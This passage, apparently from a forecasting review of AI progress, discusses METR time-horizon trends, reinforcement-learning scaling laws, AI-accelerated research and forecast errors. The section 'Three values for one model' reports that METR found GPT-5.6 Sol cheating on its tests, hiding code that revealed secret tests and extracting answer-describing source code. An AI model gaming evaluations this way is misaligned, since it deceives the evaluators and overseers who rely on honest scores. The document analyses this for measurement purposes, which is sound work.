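|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 70 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 255 hours |
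| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1,600 hours |
| Later reading | About 4 months | 8-fold | 340 hours |

The slowest trend leads to tasks of less than two working weeks, and the fastest to tasks of about nine months.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The speed-up is probably real, since the older tasks show it too, but the 89-day figure is too uncertain to project years ahead.

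### Three values for one model

By mid-2026, the leading models had become difficult to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

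| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these values robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, changing only the scoring rule can shift the value by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress.

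A forecaster can't simply pick the middle value. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The most cautious value, 11.3 hours, comes from counting every detected cheating attempt as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. Strong models fail on too few of these tasks, so a few successes or scoring decisions can change the estimate a lot. According to its tracker, METR has seen no sign of slowing, so it doesn't fit a curve that levels off. The early part of such a curve also looks like exponential growth, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The lack of a visible plateau therefore doesn't show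 that one is far away.

### Why progress sped up

Progress sped up around the time developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, but the timing doesn't show that this was the cause. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the change in Epoch AI's index. Such breaks are hard to date precisely, so reinforcement learning could still be the cause. But developers also spent more on training during this period, improved their data and let models think longer before answering. Tom Davidson of Forethought considers it quite plausible that better data accounts for much of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress.

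A straight line can also hide a change in what drives progress. Suppose better text adds 10 points to an index one year and 5 the next, while reinforcement learning adds 5 and then 10. The index rises by 15 points in both years. Davidson thinks something like this happened in 2025, when a shortage of good web text held progress back but new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

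The index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. This steady rise is evidence that capability trends continued to hold after training changed, because we might expect the index to jump or stall if they had not. However, the index can only reflect abilities that its benchmarks test.

Another possible cause is that AI systems now speed up AI research. METR investigated this inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

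Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Both accounts could be partly right, since AI tools make researchers faster and larger budgets let them run more experiments.

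If spending explains the acceleration, progress should slow when budgets stop growing so quickly, but if AI-assisted research explains it, better models could speed up research further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Her extrapolation requires each improvement in AI to keep making research faster, which the data shortages described in the previous section could prevent.

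### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to have regularities of its own, at least within a single training run. In October 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They fitted the share of problems a model solves, R, to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

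C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In an invented example, a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1.

| Chip-hours of reinforcement learning | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% |
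| 10,000 | 45.0% |
| 100,000 | 57.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.7% |

The third tenfold increase costs 900,000 chip-hours and adds only 2.4 percentage points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of training and used them to predict the rest, including for a run of 100,000 chip-hours. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling on performance, while others mainly helped the model approach that ceiling with less computation. A developer can therefore compare methods in small runs, though the method that is ahead early may have the lower ceiling.

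The curve has to level off because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but the measurements show that it can level off well below that, at a point that depends on the training method and the model. Most of the measurements used new problems similar to those in training. They don't show how far the skills transfer to different problems, or what happens when a developer keeps replacing the training problems with harder ones.

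Training on new problems can take a model past its previous performance limit. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments, self-play passed the projected limit of ordinary reinforcement learning. A forecast for adaptively chosen data would therefore have to predict how often developers can start a new performance curve and what shape each curve will take, and nobody has yet published a tested law for doing so.

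*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar regularity in how agents improve while they work on a task. The study tested ten model versions on 71 long tasks, such as optimising software and proving theorems. Curves fitted to the early part of each run predicted later scores with a typical error of 2.3 points out of 100, moderately better than the 3.1 points from assuming no further improvement. In one of the two test sets, the predictions extrapolated only from eight hours of work to twelve.

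The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the first and last measured intervals, but the average share of models that improved on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. A rising average can therefore hide that many models have stopped improving. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores in formal mathematics, but their scores later diverged, so early scores alone didn't show which would gain more from extra time. These results concern computation at answer time and don't show how ability grows with reinforcement-learning training.

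### The cost of more reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that improving models through reinforcement learning takes a very large amount of computation. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, one showing accuracy against training computation and the other against thinking time. A given proportional increase in training computation raised accuracy about half as much as the same increase in thinking time. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

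Ord also thinks that part of the recent progress can't be repeated. Developers started with so little reinforcement learning that they could multiply it many times over without spending much more in total. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, making it ten times larger raises the total cost by only 9%. If it takes up half of the budget, the same increase makes the training run 5.5 times as expensive.

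Josh You of Epoch AI made a related projection in May 2025. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training computation for reasoning as o1, which came out only months earlier. He pointed out that at this rate, the computation used for reasoning training would catch up with that of whole training runs within about a year. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training computation, roughly fourfold a year, so he expected that improvements in reasoning might slow.

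The arithmetic behind both arguments is sound, since no part of a budget can outgrow the whole for long. But slower growth in computation doesn't have to slow progress in ability by the same amount, because better methods, better tasks and stronger base models can all increase how much ability each chip-hour adds. Ord's estimate also comes from charts for a single early model, tested largely on competition mathematics, so it may not apply to current systems.

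By September 2026, Epoch AI's index did not show the slowdown that You had considered possible. We can't tell whether growth in reinforcement-learning computation has slowed, because the leading developers don't publish how much they use. Ord expects noticeable slowing from 2027 onwards, so it is too early to test his forecast.

### Forecasts and results

Several forecasts that relied on older trends proved too low. In METR's January estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. At the older trend's rate of one doubling every 196 days, the best model nine months later would have had a horizon of about 157 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, about twice that. A twofold error is fairly small for an exponential forecast, but if it kept growing at the same rate, it would be about sixfold after two years.

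Forecasts of AI's effect on research may also have been too low. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right and most of the doubling in pace comes from AI, AI's contribution is a factor of more than 1.5. The bottom of METR's range is compatible with Greenblatt's forecast.

On real research work, by contrast, some forecasts look much too high. Naam uses data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

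Some of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might need only a tenth as long. Dividing by ten leaves the benchmark extrapolations about three to four times too high, and *AI 2027* still more than ten times too high. The remaining error is serious, but a few doublings would cover it.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster growth at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, and in October they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The length of tasks agents could complete at these rates had therefore more than doubled in seven months,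 at least as fast as METR's original trend.

Both patterns can be true if models are improving quickly at many hard tasks while still failing at a minority of ordinary ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Whether agents reach an 80% success rate across all kinds of work depends heavily on the kinds they do worst. However, these are OpenAI's own measurements, and researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March.

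Forecasters who wrongly predicted a plateau had correctly noticed that one source of progress was running out, but they gave too little weight to what might replace it. Others forecast too little progress because they treated an average over many years as a fixed rate. Forecasters who now extend the faster trend without asking what supports it could make the same mistake and predict too much progress.

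### What to track now

A forecaster needs to know where new training tasks come from. If people write most of them, progress depends on how many experts developers can hire and how quickly they work. If models write them, it depends on whether the tasks stay varied and the checks remain accurate. Davidson distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data, which matters because a million more coding exercises won't help with a skill that none of them requires. Useful figures would include the share of tasks that models write, the cost of each usable task and the number of skills the tasks cover.

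The share of work that a verifier can check matters as much as how well models do on that share. If checkable work takes up 60% of the time spent on a research project and AI makes that work ten times faster, the whole project becomes 2.2 times faster. Making the same work a hundred times faster raises this only to 2.5, while making 80% of the work ten times faster raises it to 3.6. In this example, extending AI to more kinds of work helps more than speeding up the work it already does.

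Forecasts should also account for verifier errors. The gap between METR's lowest and highest values for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on attempts to get around the test. If that gap grows with each new model, higher scores become weaker evidence of greater ability. According to METR's tracker, agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it, so forecasters should compare the two kinds of score over time.

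The most informative figure for reinforcement-learning computation would be its share of total training computation. If the share is small, reinforcement-learning computation can still grow quickly and fairly cheaply. Once the share is large, that growth has to slow to the pace of the whole training budget, and further acceleration has to come from better methods or tasks. If developers published curves like those of Khatri and colleagues, readers could also see how close a training run is to its performance ceiling.

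Transfer to untrained tasks is the hardest of these to measure, because outsiders rarely know which tasks a model was trained on. METR has begun to test work that is hard to check automatically. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual argument. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks.

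Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some AI abilities are still improving exponentially but that models do less well on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the view that skills learned from checkable tasks transfer only partly, but results from one date don't show how quickly the gap between checkable tasks and judgement tasks is changing.

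*GDPx*, a benchmark introduced in November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), covers eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design. The best model scored only 12%, which leaves plenty of room to observe progress. But the score will be a good measure of transfer only while developers aren't training on similar tasks. Forecasters therefore need results from several generations of models on tasks that stay private. If those scores rise along with scores in coding, forecasters have reason to extend the coding trend to other work. If they stay flat, each new field will probably need its own training tasks and its own forecast.
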